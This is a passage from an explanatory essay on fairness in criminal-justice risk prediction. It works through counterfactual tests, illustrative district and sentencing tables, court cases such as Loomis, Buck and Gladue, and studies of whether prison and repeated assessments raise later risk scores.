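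Loi and colleagues also consider a principle from Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), that a model is unjust if its designer could improve its performance for a disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss for an advantaged one. Suppose a model is right about 90% of white defendants and 80% of Black ones, and better data would change these figures to 89% and 87%. Under this principle, the designer should probably collect the data, though people may disagree about which losses are disproportionate. Lazar and Stone think that a gap in performance matters more when the disadvantaged group suffers deeper injustice, and when injustice explains the gap. This gives a reason to care about history even when nobody can trace its effect on an individual score. The principle doesn't distinguish between the police systems, because both operate in the same unjust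 society.

Another possibility is that forecasts are worse than the cameras because they fail to respect people's ability to choose. But a test of stress hormones would also ignore a defendant's choices, and Loi and colleagues expect many people to find it less troubling than a prediction from his postcode, though readers may not share that reaction. The cameras may instead be better because they respond to actual crimes, while a forecast would be the same whether or not a crime occurred. That can't be the whole explanation, since few people object to stationing officers at a large public event before any crime has occurred.

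They propose instead to consider whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the relevant injustice, a test they call counterfactual independence. The first step is to identify what makes the evidence informative. Past crime predicts future crime in some neighbourhoods because redlining led to segregation, then to underfunded schools, a lack of jobs and concentrated poverty. They expect that without those injustices, crime would be spread more evenly and past records would no longer help predict it, so the forecasts fail the test. Camera footage passes because a camera would still record whoever stood in front of it. Crime records from a busy railway station also pass, because crowds would attract pickpockets even in a just society.

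Failing the test is a reason to be cautious about using the evidence to punish people, but it doesn't rule out using the evidence. It also strengthens the case for using the evidence to help them. A city might respond to the same crime records with street lighting or community mediation instead of more patrols.

The test changes the injustice and leaves race alone, so it avoids the original form of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Someone could still reply that injustice has shaped so much of society that nobody can say what would remain without it. Loi and colleagues answer that we can be fairly sure about cameras and eyewitnesses, and that reasonable confidence is enough. That answer is plausible for their clear cases but less convincing for a criminal record, because we would need to know how often people would reoffend in a society that has never existed.

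The test also permits more than Hellman's principle does. It concerns only whether injustice makes a fact informative, so a decision can pass even if it relies on a disadvantage that injustice caused. In one medical example, injustice has given a group more diabetes, and diabetes makes a drug less effective. That biological effect would exist in any society, so a hospital that takes it into account passes the test. An employer could likewise reject Aliyah, whose poor school left her without skills, because a lack of skills would predict poor work in a just society too.

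### One score, different verdicts

Suppose a city has two districts of 1,000 people each. In both districts, 200 people committed a drug offence last year. Of these offenders, 60% will offend again this year, and so will 10% of everyone else. The police arrested 75% of last year's offenders in the first district and 25% in the second. The first district is 80% Black and the second 80% white, and race makes no other difference. A score flags everyone the police arrested last year.

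| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will offend this year | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged | 130 | 70 |
| Will offend, among those flagged | 78 (60%) | 42 (60%) |
| Flagged, among those who will not offend | 52 of 800 (6.5%) | 28 of 800 (3.5%) |
| Flagged, among those who will offend | 78 of 200 (39%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

A flag is equally good evidence about people of either race, so the score has equal predictive value for those it flags. If causal equal protection also covers predictions of future crime, the tests that consider history have the following results.

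| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Race affects where people live, which affects arrests |
| Causal equal protection | Fails | Being Black raises a non-offender's risk of a flag |
| Equal selection rates, under the natural rule | Fails | The groups offend equally, but arrests measure offending unequally |
| Fair equality of chances, if only future offending justifies a flag | Fails | People who behave alike have different chances of a flag |
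| Fair equality of chances, if a past arrest justifies a flag | Passes | Everyone with an arrest gets a flag, and nobody else does |
| Predictive justice | Unclear | It depends on which errors count and what reducing them would cost |
| Counterfactual independence | Unclear | It depends on why past offenders reoffend |

It is unclear whether the score satisfies predictive justice, because it wrongly flags more Black residents than white residents but makes more errors overall for white residents (186, compared with 174 for Black residents). Whether it performs worse for Black residents depends on how much worse it is to wrongly flag someone than to miss an offender.

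In the last row, the score passes if only the policing is unjust. Unequal policing explains why more Black residents have arrests, but not why arrests predict offending. If the police caught half the offenders in each district, someone with an arrest would still have a 60% chance of offending, compared with 20% for residents in general. But if people reoffend because discrimination keeps them out of legal work, an arrest might predict little in a just society, in which case the score would fail. Loi and colleagues suspect something like this is true of prior arrests, and they expect COMPAS to fail for similar reasons. They think a tool using only details of the current offence, such as credible threats, could pass.

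A court could satisfy causal equal protection by randomly flagging one in three people arrested in the first district. Each district would then have 50 flags, and 2.5% of non-offenders of each race would be flagged. But two people with the same record and the same 60% risk would have very different chances of being flagged because of where they live. The court would also miss 60 more people who will offend. It would still have to decide how much these drawbacks matter, even after counting the unequal policing in one group's favour.

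### What a fixed dataset leaves out

The table also doesn't show what happens after the city starts using the score. Suppose officials send more patrols wherever the police made arrests, so that the police catch 90% of offenders in the first district and 10% in the second. If people offend as before, next year's score will flag 148 Black residents and 52 white ones.

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that tests on a fixed dataset can't be enough because they ignore how people and institutions respond to decisions. In one lending model, requiring equal treatment of two groups could raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's later credit scores, depending on how defaults affected borrowers' future access to credit. The original data didn't show that effect.

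In an experiment with real computer science admissions data, researchers trained a model to admit men and women at equal rates without using sex as an input. The model learned to favour applicants in subfields with more women, such as human-computer interaction. As a result, women in the most male-dominated subfields did worse, and applicants of either sex had an incentive to misstate their interests. If enough did so, the method would no longer equalise admission rates.

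Considering a longer period can also make a conflict between criteria less severe. In a labour market model that Fazelpour and colleagues cite, employers use a group-conscious policy for a limited time, after which group-blind hiring can sustain equality. A test applied only while the policy is in force would show unequal treatment, and one applied only afterwards would not show how the equality was achieved.

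Fazelpour and colleagues would therefore judge the whole course of a policy, including how quickly it reduces injustice, whom it harms along the way, and whether it would still work if other institutions didn't cooperate. They also want people with different perspectives to help decide what the models include. A city might reasonably choose a slower improvement that is likely to last over a better result that depends on everything going to plan.

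This is a strong objection to permanently certifying a tool as fair. It's a weaker objection to formal methods, since much of the evidence for it comes from mathematical models and simulations. Those models depend heavily on their assumptions, which is a harder problem. Fazelpour and colleagues accept this and offer considerations to weigh instead of a formula. They don't say how a court should decide a case while the long-term effects are unknown.

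Ben Green reaches a related conclusion in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He contrasts formal fairness, which concerns an isolated decision, with substantive fairness, which starts from the social inequality around it. Reformers can try to change the conditions that give groups different risks, or change the decision so that a high score does less harm. In the city with two districts, that could mean improving access to jobs and drug treatment, or offering flagged people support instead of detaining them. The unequal error rates would matter much less if people flagged by mistake had to attend an unnecessary appointment instead of being jailed. But legislatures and city governments would have to make most of these changes, and a judge may have to sentence someone before they do.

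## What risk predictions can justify in criminal sentencing

A risk score gives a judge a reason to impose a longer sentence only if one purpose of the sentence is to prevent future crime. Suppose two men, aged 20 and 45, commit a burglary together. Neither has a record, and they are equally to blame. A calibrated tool puts the younger man's chance of reoffending at 60% and the older man's at 15%. If the sentence is meant only to punish them for the burglary, that difference is no reason to keep the younger man in prison longer.

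### Desert, prevention and the range between them

On the desert view, also called retributivism, a sentence should match the offender's blame for the crime he committed. The two burglars are equally to blame, so they deserve the same sentence. Even if the tool could predict each man's future with certainty, a crime the younger man will commit next year would not add to his blame for this burglary. A judge who accepted only this view would have no reason to use the score or to decide which statistical criterion it should satisfy.

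Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to detaining someone for a crime he hasn't committed. Doing so arguably fails to respect him as a responsible agent, a problem that an audit for racial bias would not detect.

Prior convictions complicate the desert view because some retributivists think a person who offends again after a conviction is more to blame than a first offender. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) describes a compromise proposed by the legal scholar John Monahan. Monahan would let judges consider risk only through factors that also bear on blame, which he limits to past and present criminal conduct.

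If the aim is incapacitation, which means preventing crime by keeping people locked up, the younger burglar's score is a direct reason to hold him longer. Laufer traces "selective incapacitation" to the criminologists Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse, who proposed in 1982 that courts use actuarial evidence to identify and confine the most dangerous offenders. Taken alone, this aim sets no limit based on the crime, so a court could hold a high-risk shoplifter longer than a low-risk murderer.

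Starr adds that to prevent crime, a judge needs to know how much a sentence would change a defendant's risk, but a risk score only measures how high the risk is. Suppose one defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending over five years if he gets probation and a 58% chance if he spends the first year in prison and loses his job as a result. For another defendant, the figures are 40% and 25%. Prison would prevent far more crime in the second case, but a judge who looked only at the risk on probation would send the first defendant to prison.

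The goal of rehabilitation gives a judge reason to use the score when choosing treatment or supervision. It rarely supports a longer prison term, unless the treatment is available only in prison and takes that long. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the majority cites an American Bar Association warning that placing low-risk people with higher-risk ones can make the low-risk people more likely to reoffend. In *Tapia v. United States* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges may not lengthen a prison term to promote rehabilitation.

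Many lawyers combine these aims using limiting retributivism, a theory associated with the criminologist Norval Morris. Desert is too imprecise to fix an exact sentence, but it rules out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient. Within the remaining range, the judge may consider risk. If the burglary deserves between two and four years, the older man might get two and the younger man four. The prediction then doubles the younger man's sentence, though neither man gets more than he deserves.

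Slobogin (2024), in *Preventive Justice*, defends risk algorithms within this framework. At least in theory, he expects them to shorten sentences for low-risk offenders and reduce the number of people in prison from all ethnicities, while still protecting the public from the most dangerous offenders. Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, also allows that risk may help a judge choose among deserved punishments. But she holds that risk can't justify punishment by itself, because punishment expresses moral condemnation and a probability is only a fact.

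The younger burglar can still complain that he and his partner did the same thing. The reply that four years isn't more than he deserves is convincing only if the range of deserved sentences is fairly narrow. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, faced up to seventeen and a half years for fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. If a court treats everything from probation to the legal maximum as deserved, desert barely limits the sentence, and the prediction can largely determine it.

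### Traits that add risk but not blame

The burglars differ in risk mainly because of their ages. Starr objects to basing sentences on traits like age, which are not offences. When she wrote, courts in at least twenty states were using risk tools in sentencing, and many of the tools included age, sex, employment, education, family background or neighbourhood. Missouri's presentence reports included a score from −8 to 7, where higher was better. The table shows how many points some differences between defendants were worth.

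| Difference | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Under 22 instead of over 45 | 3 |
| Unemployed high school dropout instead of employed graduate | 3 |
| Has served time in prison | 1 |
| Four or more misdemeanours that led to jail | 1 |
| Has had parole or probation revoked | 1 |
| Has escaped from prison | 1 |
| Type and seriousness of the current crime | 0 |

A 20-year-old with no job and no diploma therefore lost six points and could not score above 1, which counted as "average", even with a clean record and a minor offence. Someone with every item of criminal history on the list, including several not shown here, lost eight points.

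Risk and blame conflict most clearly when defendants are young. Courts usually treat young people as less blameworthy, but youth raises their predicted risk. A judge could take six months off a sentence because the defendant was immature and add six months because immature people are more likely to reoffend. Age differs from the other traits because everyone is young at some point, so a rule that is harsh on the young needn't disadvantage anyone over a whole lifetime. Starr accepts that age discrimination is often harmless for this reason. She is more concerned about age in combination with sex and poverty, since the burden then falls mostly on young, poor men of colour. In 2009, Black men in the United States were about fifty times as likely as white women to be in prison or jail.

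Losing a job doesn't make a burglary worse either. Starr thinks the Supreme Court already rejected unemployment as a reason for imprisonment in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). Bearden had lost his job and couldn't finish paying a fine, and Georgia defended revoking his probation partly by citing studies that linked unemployment to reoffending. The Court refused to let the state treat his poverty as evidence of danger.

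Neighbourhood has even less to do with blame. Pennsylvania developed a tool that added points for the counties that contain Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and treated rural counties as the lowest risk. Two people with the same crime and record could get different scores because one lived in a city. A tool that adds points for being male adds them for every offence, even one for which women reoffend as often as men.

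Defenders of the tools reply that judges have always predicted risk, often from these same traits and without admitting it. The American Law Institute took this view in the commentary to its revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law. It noted that judges and parole officials assess risk daily, and that their intuitions are unreliable. If the developer discloses the formula, a defendant can at least see which traits count.

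Starr answers that the few studies comparing such tools with human predictions of reoffending have mixed results, and that the demographic and economic traits add little accuracy. If she is right, courts could drop those traits and predict reoffending almost as well.

Her other argument is about the message a state sends by telling judges that unemployed people should get longer sentences than employed ones. An unemployed defendant who gets an extra year serves it as punishment, so he can fairly ask what he did to deserve it that the employed defendant didn't do. A defender of the practice can say that the sentence responds to danger, not poverty, but that doesn't answer his question. An insurer that charged the two men different premiums would not owe them that kind of answer.

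### Criminal history and race

Starr and Monahan would both accept a tool based on criminal conduct. Harcourt (2015), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, thinks such a tool would still be the wrong way to reduce imprisonment. He argues that risk assessment now depends mainly on criminal history, which has become a proxy for race. If prisons release people with low scores, white prisoners will benefit most and the remaining population will be more disproportionately Black.

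Harcourt also predicts a "ratchet effect". People in a high-risk category spend longer in prison, which damages their work, education and family life. They then look riskier the next time a court assesses them, and their group's higher risk seems to justify the longer sentences that helped produce it.

One reply is that convictions reflect conduct. Another is that judges counted prior convictions long before they used algorithms. *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq 2019) cites research from Minnesota showing that ordinary criminal-history scores can have strongly unequal effects by race. Getting rid of the software would not solve that problem. Harcourt can agree, since he objects to both human and statistical predictions of danger.

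Harcourt's argument about imbalance also depends on whether one measures the Black share of the prison population or the number of Black people in prison. Suppose a prison holds 600 Black and 400 white people, and a risk-based programme releases 100 Black and 150 white prisoners. The Black share rises from 60% to 67%, although 100 fewer Black people are in prison. Harcourt emphasises the share, while Slobogin emphasises the number, predicting that fewer people of all ethnicities would be in prison. The number matters more for the 100 Black people released and their families. The share matters because of the stigma of a prison system that holds mainly Black people, and because white voters may lose interest in further reform once it no longer affects people they know.

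Harcourt avoids this choice by proposing to reduce prison admissions instead of using predictions to shorten sentences. His reason, given in the 2010 version of *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, is that the prison population grew mainly because courts sent more people to prison, not because they imposed longer terms.

### Sex in *Loomis* and race in *Buck*

American courts have treated predictions based on sex very differently from predictions based on race. In Wisconsin, prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violence. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He was sentenced to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

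Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the formula's accuracy because it was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On sex, it reasoned that men reoffend more than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both, and that using sex promotes accuracy, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It added that Loomis hadn't shown that the trial judge relied on his sex.

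The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The answer affects the argument about accuracy, although the court thought it didn't matter. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. If so, greater accuracy meant higher scores for men, and the defendants who benefited were women. The state said that the software ranked each person against others of the same sex. Since men are riskier on average, this would usually give a man a lower rank than comparing him with everyone. A score of 7 would also indicate less danger in a woman than in a man, as the Broward County figures suggest it did. A judge who didn't know this would read the scores less accurately because of the adjustment.

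The court restricted how judges may use the scores. They may use them to divert low-risk people from prison, to set conditions of supervision and to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though a score can't be the deciding factor in that assessment. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The court explained that COMPAS predicts reoffending, while sentences also serve other purposes, including retribution. It quoted scholars who warn against using risk to give people "more time than they morally deserve".

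Those limits are hard to apply to Loomis's own case. The trial judge cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation, which is close to deciding on prison. The court upheld the sentence because there were independent reasons for it and the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If that is true, the score made no difference to the sentence. Otherwise, the judge used it in a way the court prohibited, but a defendant can rarely prove that.

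Risk predictions once used race openly. According to Laufer, Ernest Burgess, the sociologist who built an early statistical tool for parole in 1928, was preoccupied with parolees' race and national origin, and a California score used race as one of only four factors as late as the 1970s. Stevenson and Cox, in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, point out that "tainted origins" don't automatically condemn present-day tools. But this history helps explain why American law is so hostile to evidence like that in *Buck v. Davis* (2017).

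A Texas jury could sentence Duane Buck to death for murder only if it found that he would probably commit violent crimes in the future. His own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison but had listed being Black as a statistical factor that made future violence more likely. The jury sentenced him to death. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." The Court decided six to two that Buck's lawyer had failed him by presenting the psychologist's evidence.

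Because the Court didn't ask whether the psychologist's statistics were right, *Buck* suggests that accuracy can't justify using race as evidence of danger. In *Loomis*, however, accuracy was the main justification for using sex. Taken literally, Roberts's principle would also rule out using sex, and probably age. The usual legal explanation for treating race and sex differently is that courts scrutinise classifications by race more strictly. A moral explanation is that the belief that Black men are violent has done exceptional harm in American courts. Neither explanation shows why a man deserves a longer sentence than a woman who committed the same crime.

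### Sentencing that considers a group's history

Some legal systems ask judges to consider a group's history as a reason to avoid imprisoning an offender. Since 1996, Canada's Criminal Code has required judges to consider all reasonable alternatives to prison for every offender, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this rule in *R. v. Gladue* (1999), the case of a young Cree woman who had killed her partner. The court noted that Indigenous people made up about 3% of the population and 12% of federal prisoners.

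Under *Gladue*, judges must consider the systemic and background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous person before the court, such as poverty, family breakdown and displacement. They must also consider which sanctions suit the person's heritage. The rule doesn't guarantee a shorter sentence, and Gladue's own three-year sentence stood. In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the court added that offenders don't have to prove that these factors caused their crime, though the factors must bear on how much they are to blame or on the choice of sanction.

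A statistical tool might use the same facts to predict that an Indigenous defendant will reoffend. The Supreme Court of Canada considered such tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case brought by a Métis prisoner. The court found that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to use accurate information by relying on risk tools for years without checking whether they worked for Indigenous people.

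A much smaller measure caused controversy in England and Wales in 2025. In March, the Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, listed groups for whom judges should normally request a pre-sentence report. These reports describe an offender's circumstances and can make a judge more willing to consider a community sentence. The list included ethnic, cultural and faith minorities, but also women, young adults and anyone facing a first prison sentence or a sentence of two years or less.

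The Conservative politician Robert Jenrick called this "two-tier" justice, and the Labour government also objected that it breached equality before the law. The Council replied that a report only gives the judge more information. It refused to rewrite the guideline but suspended it just before it was due to take effect. In June, Parliament passed the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025, which bars guidelines on these reports from singling out offenders by personal characteristics such as race, religion or cultural background, but still lets judges order a report on any offender.

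The government's strongest point was that a white man who grew up in care and poverty may need a report as much as a member of an ethnic minority does. But the list would have covered many such men, since it included everyone facing a short or first prison sentence. A report also doesn't always help the offender, because it usually includes a risk assessment that some offenders would be better off if the judge never saw.

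*Gladue* requires more of a judge than the English guideline did, because it affects the choice of sentence and not just the information available. But it is easier to defend in one respect, because the judge has to consider how a particular history of dispossession affected the person in court, whereas the English guideline treated membership of a very broad category as a reason to find out more. Under the 2025 Act, judges may still consider the same hardships, but they must recognize the need for a report without a guideline that names the group.

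### Whether disadvantage reduces blame

*Gladue* assumes that an unjust history can make someone less blameworthy. One argument for this is that people who grow up amid violence, bad schools and unemployment have had less opportunity to live within the law, so breaking it shows less about their character. In the 1970s the American judge David Bazelon argued that juries should be able to consider whether a defendant's "rotten social background" made it unjust to blame him. The philosopher Antony Duff argues instead that a state may lose its standing to call people to account if it has treated them unjustly. On his view, a burglar can be fully responsible for a burglary and still object that the state is in no position to condemn him.

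The first argument fits sentencing better because it allows for degrees. Under limiting retributivism, it can lower the range of sentences a judge may impose. If deprivation lowers the range for a burglary from 2–4 years to 1–3 years, even the riskiest deprived burglar can't get more than three. The judge can then accept the risk score as accurate and still apply the lower maximum. Without that maximum, a judge might take a year off because of the defendant's childhood and add it back because the same childhood predicts crime.

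A partial excuse doesn't require that nobody in the same situation could have resisted. Courts treat provocation as a reason for leniency, though most people who are provoked don't kill. Similarly, deprivation could be a partial excuse even though most people from deprived neighbourhoods don't commit serious crimes. Some may still object that it is condescending to expect less of them.

A more serious objection is that leniency may help one disadvantaged person at the expense of another. Huq relies on evidence that most crime takes place within racial groups, so the people a violent Black offender endangers are usually Black too. They have often faced the same bad schools and lack of work, and leniency could leave them less safe. Huq notes that some Black politicians and police chiefs supported harsh drug policies for this reason, although he thinks James Forman's history of those policies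 shows that these leaders were wrong about the effects.

Canadian law now reflects both concerns. Amendments passed in 2019 require judges to put denunciation and deterrence first when an offender abuses a vulnerable person, including someone who is vulnerable because she is "Aboriginal and female". A judge sentencing an Indigenous man for assaulting an Indigenous woman must apply both this provision and *Gladue*.

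The argument about victims shows that the state owes them protection, but not that the offender is more to blame, since his blame for a robbery doesn't depend on whether his victim was as poor as he was. Longer sentences are only one way to provide that protection. Huq and Mayson both cite a study by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey and colleagues, which estimated that ten additional community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduced a city's murder rate by 9% and its violent crime rate by 6%. Such programmes protect potential victims without requiring a judge to decide how blameworthy anyone is, but they don't help a judge who has to sentence a man who is dangerous now.

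### What a court could do with a high score

The main proposals differ in how they change prison terms. Suppose 60 Black and 40 white defendants are equally to blame and deserve between two and four years in prison. Thirty-six of the Black defendants and 14 of the white defendants have high risk scores. These invented numbers give the following results.

| Policy | Average for Black defendants | Average for white defendants | Total prison years |
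|---|---|---|---|
| Four years for a high score, two for a low one | 3.2 | 2.7 | 300 |
| Three years for everyone, whatever the score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Three years, reduced to two for a low score | 2.6 | 2.35 | 250 |
| Four or two years, with a higher threshold that reclassifies 12 Black defendants | 2.8 | 2.7 | 276 |
| Two years for everyone, with extra help for people with high scores | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 |

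The table leaves out the crimes that longer sentences would prevent, as well as any that prison would later cause.

Abandoning risk removes the racial gap in this example because the defendants are equally to blame. It also adds a year to the sentences of 50 low-risk people, 24 of them Black. If a cautious legislature set the standard sentence at four years, the total would rise to 400 years. How lenient the policy is therefore depends on the standard sentence. A court would also have to do more than remove the software, because judges could still base sentences on their own guesses about danger. Mayson expects those guesses to be at least as racially unequal as an algorithm's predictions, and the inequality to be harder to detect.

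Compared with a flat three years, using scores only to reduce sentences lowers the average sentence for both races, though it falls more for white defendants. Starr doubts that courts could keep to this rule. A judge who has seen a high score may not be able to ignore it, and a judge who expects low-risk people to get a reduction later may start from a longer sentence. In the example, if judges started from four years instead of three, the reduction would produce the same sentences as the first policy.

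Starr would object even if the rule worked, because some people, like the unemployed 20-year-old in Missouri, could never qualify. She regards such reductions as special exceptions for the privileged, and fears they would make most voters even less concerned about imprisonment. Her objections are a good reason to base the reductions on conduct instead of employment or education, but a weaker reason to keep a low-risk person in prison for an extra year while waiting for a better reform.

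Huq proposes different thresholds in some cases. He asks whether a policy harms a racial minority more than it benefits them. He argues that imprisoning Black people is especially harmful to others because it takes parents and earners from communities that already lose many people to prison, and reinforces the association of Black people with crime. Let B be the harm that detention prevents if the person would otherwise offend, C its direct cost, and S the harm it does to families and neighbours. Detention is worthwhile when the probability of offending exceeds (C + S)/B.

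For a serious crime, suppose B is 1,000 and C is 200, while S is 5 for a Black defendant and 1 for a white one. The thresholds are then 20.5% for the Black defendant and 20.1% for the white one, close enough that a court could use a single threshold. For a minor crime, if B is 20 and C is 4, the same values of S give thresholds of 45% and 25%. Huq therefore recommends a single threshold for serious crimes and a higher one for Black defendants when the crime is less serious.

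Huq doesn't aim to equalise false positive rates. A judge can't tell in advance which high-risk people would have stayed out of trouble, and children suffer when their father goes to prison whether or not the prediction was right. However, the proposal's assumptions about harm are open to challenge. Serious crimes bring longer sentences, and losing a father for ten years harms a child more than losing him for a month, so S should grow with the sentence. Huq acknowledges that states have hardly begun to measure these harms.

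People will also object that the rule treats equal risks unequally. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, report the criticism that such schemes amount to "latent affirmative action". In the example above, a white defendant with a 30% risk of a minor crime would go to jail, while a Black defendant with the same risk would not. Mayson argues that a tool that labels the same probability high for one race and low for another is no longer assessing risk. Huq could avoid Mayson's objection by leaving the scores alone and having courts respond to them differently by race. The white defendant would still be dissatisfied, particularly if his children depend on him. If the effect on families is the reason for leniency, a judge could ask about each defendant's family directly.

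Mayson, like Ben Green, would instead change what a high score leads to, so that mistaken flags do less harm. By default, courts could help people with high scores find housing, work or treatment, and detain only the few who pose an acute danger. Her proposal also suits the traits Starr objects to, such as unemployment, which is a good reason to help someone find a job even though it is a poor reason to lengthen a sentence.

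Her main example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent crime. Judges meet the participants regularly and ask what they need, and volunteers help them with jobs, housing and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. People who join may be more determined to change than those who don't, so the programme probably caused only part of the difference.

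Promised support can also go undelivered. Mayson describes a policing strategy called focused deterrence, in which officers are supposed to offer high-risk people social services as well as threaten them with harsher punishment, but often the services aren't provided and only the threats remain. A sentencing court that adopted her proposal could face the same problem, because a judge can order a prison term on the day of the hearing but can't make a city provide a job or a treatment place.

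## What happens when courts use risk scores

Several of the arguments about sentencing depend on facts about courts. Harcourt's ratchet works only if prison, or the record it leaves, raises people's later scores. Starr's objections to high scores matter most if judges act on them. A racial gap in the scores is a weaker reason to abandon a tool if judges would produce a larger gap without it.

Researchers have studied these questions at bail hearings and at sentencing, and a result from one may not hold in the other. Bail judges mainly have to consider whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend before trial. Sentencing judges also have to decide how much punishment someone deserves.

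### Where judges see a score at sentencing

In the *Online Appendix* to their study of Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) list 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Some entries rely on sources from 2014 or earlier, so the list is only a rough guide to practice in 2026. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) still includes sentencing among the decisions that use risk tools, and describes judges as engaging cautiously with AI.

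Pennsylvania law requires a risk tool, which, according to Laufer, the state introduced in 2019 after a decade of dispute. The tool identifies people with especially high or low risk so that judges can seek more information about them. Virginia includes risk scores in its sentencing guidelines. For people convicted of rape or sexual assault, a high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. For people with low scores convicted of certain drug, theft and fraud offenses, the guidelines recommend probation or a shorter jail term. Judges in Virginia can ignore either recommendation.

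### Whether prison makes people riskier

Laufer tested whether prison affected later punishment, using court records from Philadelphia, where judges had not used algorithms in sentencing. He collected 12,066 case summaries from 2011, and his main analysis covered 6,215 cases. He used linear regression to relate the maximum term a judge imposed to any further sentences the person received up to two years after the minimum term ended. He adjusted for age, sex, race, criminal history, the seriousness of the crime, and the scores each person would have had on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common pretrial tool.

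Each extra day of confinement was associated with 0.129 extra days in later sentences, or about 47 days for each extra year. To compare people who had committed the same crime, Laufer repeated the analysis for 1,473 people whose only conviction was for a single drug-dealing felony. The estimate fell to 0.094, or about 34 days for each extra year.

These figures may not measure an effect of prison. Judges may give longer terms to people who already seem likely to reoffend, perhaps because of juvenile records that Laufer couldn't see. Those people would receive more sentences later even if prison changed nothing, as Laufer acknowledges. He also measured the length of new sentences rather than the number of new crimes. If judges punish a second offence more severely because the first one led to a long term, the figure can rise without any change in behaviour. The estimates weakened as he followed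 people for longer, up to five years.

Better studies use courts that assign cases to judges at random. People who get a harsh judge there are on average like those who get a lenient one, so researchers can attribute later differences to the sentences. Laufer cites a 2017 study by Harding and colleagues that used this method in Michigan and found that a prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment by 18–19%. But people can return to prison for breaking parole rules without committing a crime. Laufer also cites Bhati and Piquero, who found that imprisonment had little effect on offending and traced most returns to such violations. A 2009 paper he cites by Nagin and colleagues found either no effect or a slight increase in crime.

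In Virginia, defendants just above and just below the cutoff for a low-risk recommendation had almost the same risk score, but judges incarcerated those above it more often. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants on either side of the cutoff in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

Their result could be true even if prison makes people more dangerous after release, because they count crimes from sentencing, which includes time when prisoners could not commit the crimes that people on probation could. Suppose that out of 100 people on probation, 20 would commit a felony in the first year and 10 in each of the next two. If a year in prison prevented the first 20 but raised the later figure to 12 a year, the three-year total would fall from 40 to 24, even though people would be riskier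 after release. The total matters more for public safety, but Harcourt's argument depends more on the risk after release, because that is when a court might assess someone again. Even if prison has no effect on behaviour, a tool that adds points for past imprisonment will give former prisoners higher risk scores.

Studies of detention before trial more consistently find harm. Laufer cites research by Dobbie and colleagues showing that detained defendants were more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work, partly because detention weakens their position in plea bargaining. Two other studies he cites found that detained defendants were rearrested more often after their cases ended. These defendants had not been convicted when the court detained them, so the results don't show how a longer sentence affects someone who is going to prison anyway.

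### An urn that remembers

Even a small effect could build up if courts assess the same person repeatedly. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) illustrates this with a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Drawing a blue ball represents a high-risk rating and drawing a red one represents a low-risk rating, so the share of blue balls is the person's chance of a high-risk rating next time.

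Two identical defendants each start with a 50% chance of a high-risk rating. If one draws blue and the other red, their chances next time are 2/3 and 1/3. If each draws the same colour again, the chances become 3/4 and 1/4. Later draws change the mix less because the urn is fuller, so early luck tends to last. After ten assessments, every possible number of high-risk ratings from zero to ten is equally likely. One defendant in 11 will therefore be rated high-risk all ten times, compared with about one in 1,000 if each rating were an independent coin toss.

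The number of added balls represents how strongly a rating affects later ones. If each draw adds a tenth of a ball, nearly everyone's chance of drawing blue stays fairly close to 50%. If each draw adds ten balls, a first blue draw raises that chance to 11/12, and most people's chances end up close to 0% or 100%.

The urn model doesn't widen the average gap between groups. If Black defendants start with a 60% chance of a high-risk rating and white defendants with a 40% chance, those averages stay the same, though individuals' chances diverge. In his thesis, Laufer therefore adds a small racial bias to every assessment. If the bias has a weight of 0.01 and everyone starts with a 50% chance, the average gap after ten updates is nearly ten percentage points. His formula raises Black defendants' chances and also lowers white defendants' chances, which accounts for half of that gap.

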